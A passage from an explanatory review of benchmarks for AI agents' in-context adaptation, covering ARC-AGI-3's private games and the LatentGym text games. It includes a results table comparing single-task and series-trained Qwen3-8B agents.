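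The same worry applied to the Foundation's earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on one of them, the model matched numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or named the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. The Foundation therefore made the private games unlike the public ones.

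The results are still good evidence of adaptation within a game. The designers checked that random play could not beat any level after the tutorial within a million steps, and the rules of the private games are unpublished. A model that finishes such a game efficiently must have worked out much of it while playing. Its general knowledge of games may have helped, though it can also mislead. For example, GPT-5.5 misidentified a key-combining game as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted actions testing that idea.

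### Controlling what successive tasks share

Experimenters can separate practice from difficulty more cleanly when they know exactly what there is to learn. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, June 2026) introduced seven text games in which the agent plays a series of tasks that share a hidden feature. In one game, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and is told whether each guess is too high or too low. Halving the range each time finds any number within ten guesses. But in one version the answer is always 137 or 793, so an agent that notices this needs at most two guesses.

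The range sets how hard each task is on its own, and the number of possible answers sets how hard the pattern is to spot. The experimenter can change each independently and can also choose how much the prompt reveals.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed simple patterns or failed to use them. All three are weaker than the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3. In one run, Gemini noted that the previous nine answers had all been between 1,461 and 2,278, then made 5,365, the middle of the full range, its first guess. Models sometimes did worse when the prompt described the pattern, because they applied it too rigidly.

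Mittal and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They rewarded one for single tasks and the other for its total reward over a series of ten tasks, with its history in context. The table gives the total reward over ten test tasks and the change from the first task to the last.

| Game | Untrained, total | Single-task training, total | Series training, total | Single-task training, change | Series training, change |
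|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.23 | 3.36 | 5.78 | −11% | +75% |
| Mastermind | 4.32 | 5.12 | 7.13 | −18% | +3% |
| Hangman | 3.47 | 5.53 | 6.48 | −5% | +5% |
| Word Ladder | 5.35 | 8.80 | 9.20 | −2% | +1% |
| Secretary | 4.58 | 7.07 | 7.60 | +3% | +24% |
| Wordle | 2.54 | 3.26 | 6.23 | −61% | +11% |

In number guessing, the two trained agents earned almost the same reward on the first task, about 0.35. On the last task, the series-trained agent earned 0.63 and the other 0.31, so nearly all of its lead came from adapting. In Mastermind, the series-trained agent barely improved, while the other got worse as its history grew, so much of the benefit of series training there came from learning to cope with a long context.

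On patterns held out of training, series training still beat single-task training by an average of 26%, though it did slightly worse in Secretary, a game about when to accept a candidate. In games held out entirely, it beat the untrained model by 14%. Mittal and colleagues give no single-task result for those games, so some of the 14% may come from better play in general.

They also let one agent play the first few number-guessing tasks and another take over with the full history. Using the series-trained agent for the later tasks raised the reward on those tasks by 13% to 30%. Using it for the earlier tasks raised the reward on the later ones by only 1% to 17%. Its main advantage was therefore that it used information better. The same handover would be a useful test in a game with levels. If one model failed level three but a second could finish it with the first model's notes, the first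 had recorded the right rules but failed to apply them.

These series don't get steadily harder, but the design would allow it. An experimenter could keep the same two answers, both below 100, and widen the range from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000. An agent that halves the range with each guess would need up to 7, 10 and 14 guesses, while one that had learned the answers would never need more than two. The difference would show how many guesses practice saved at each level of difficulty.
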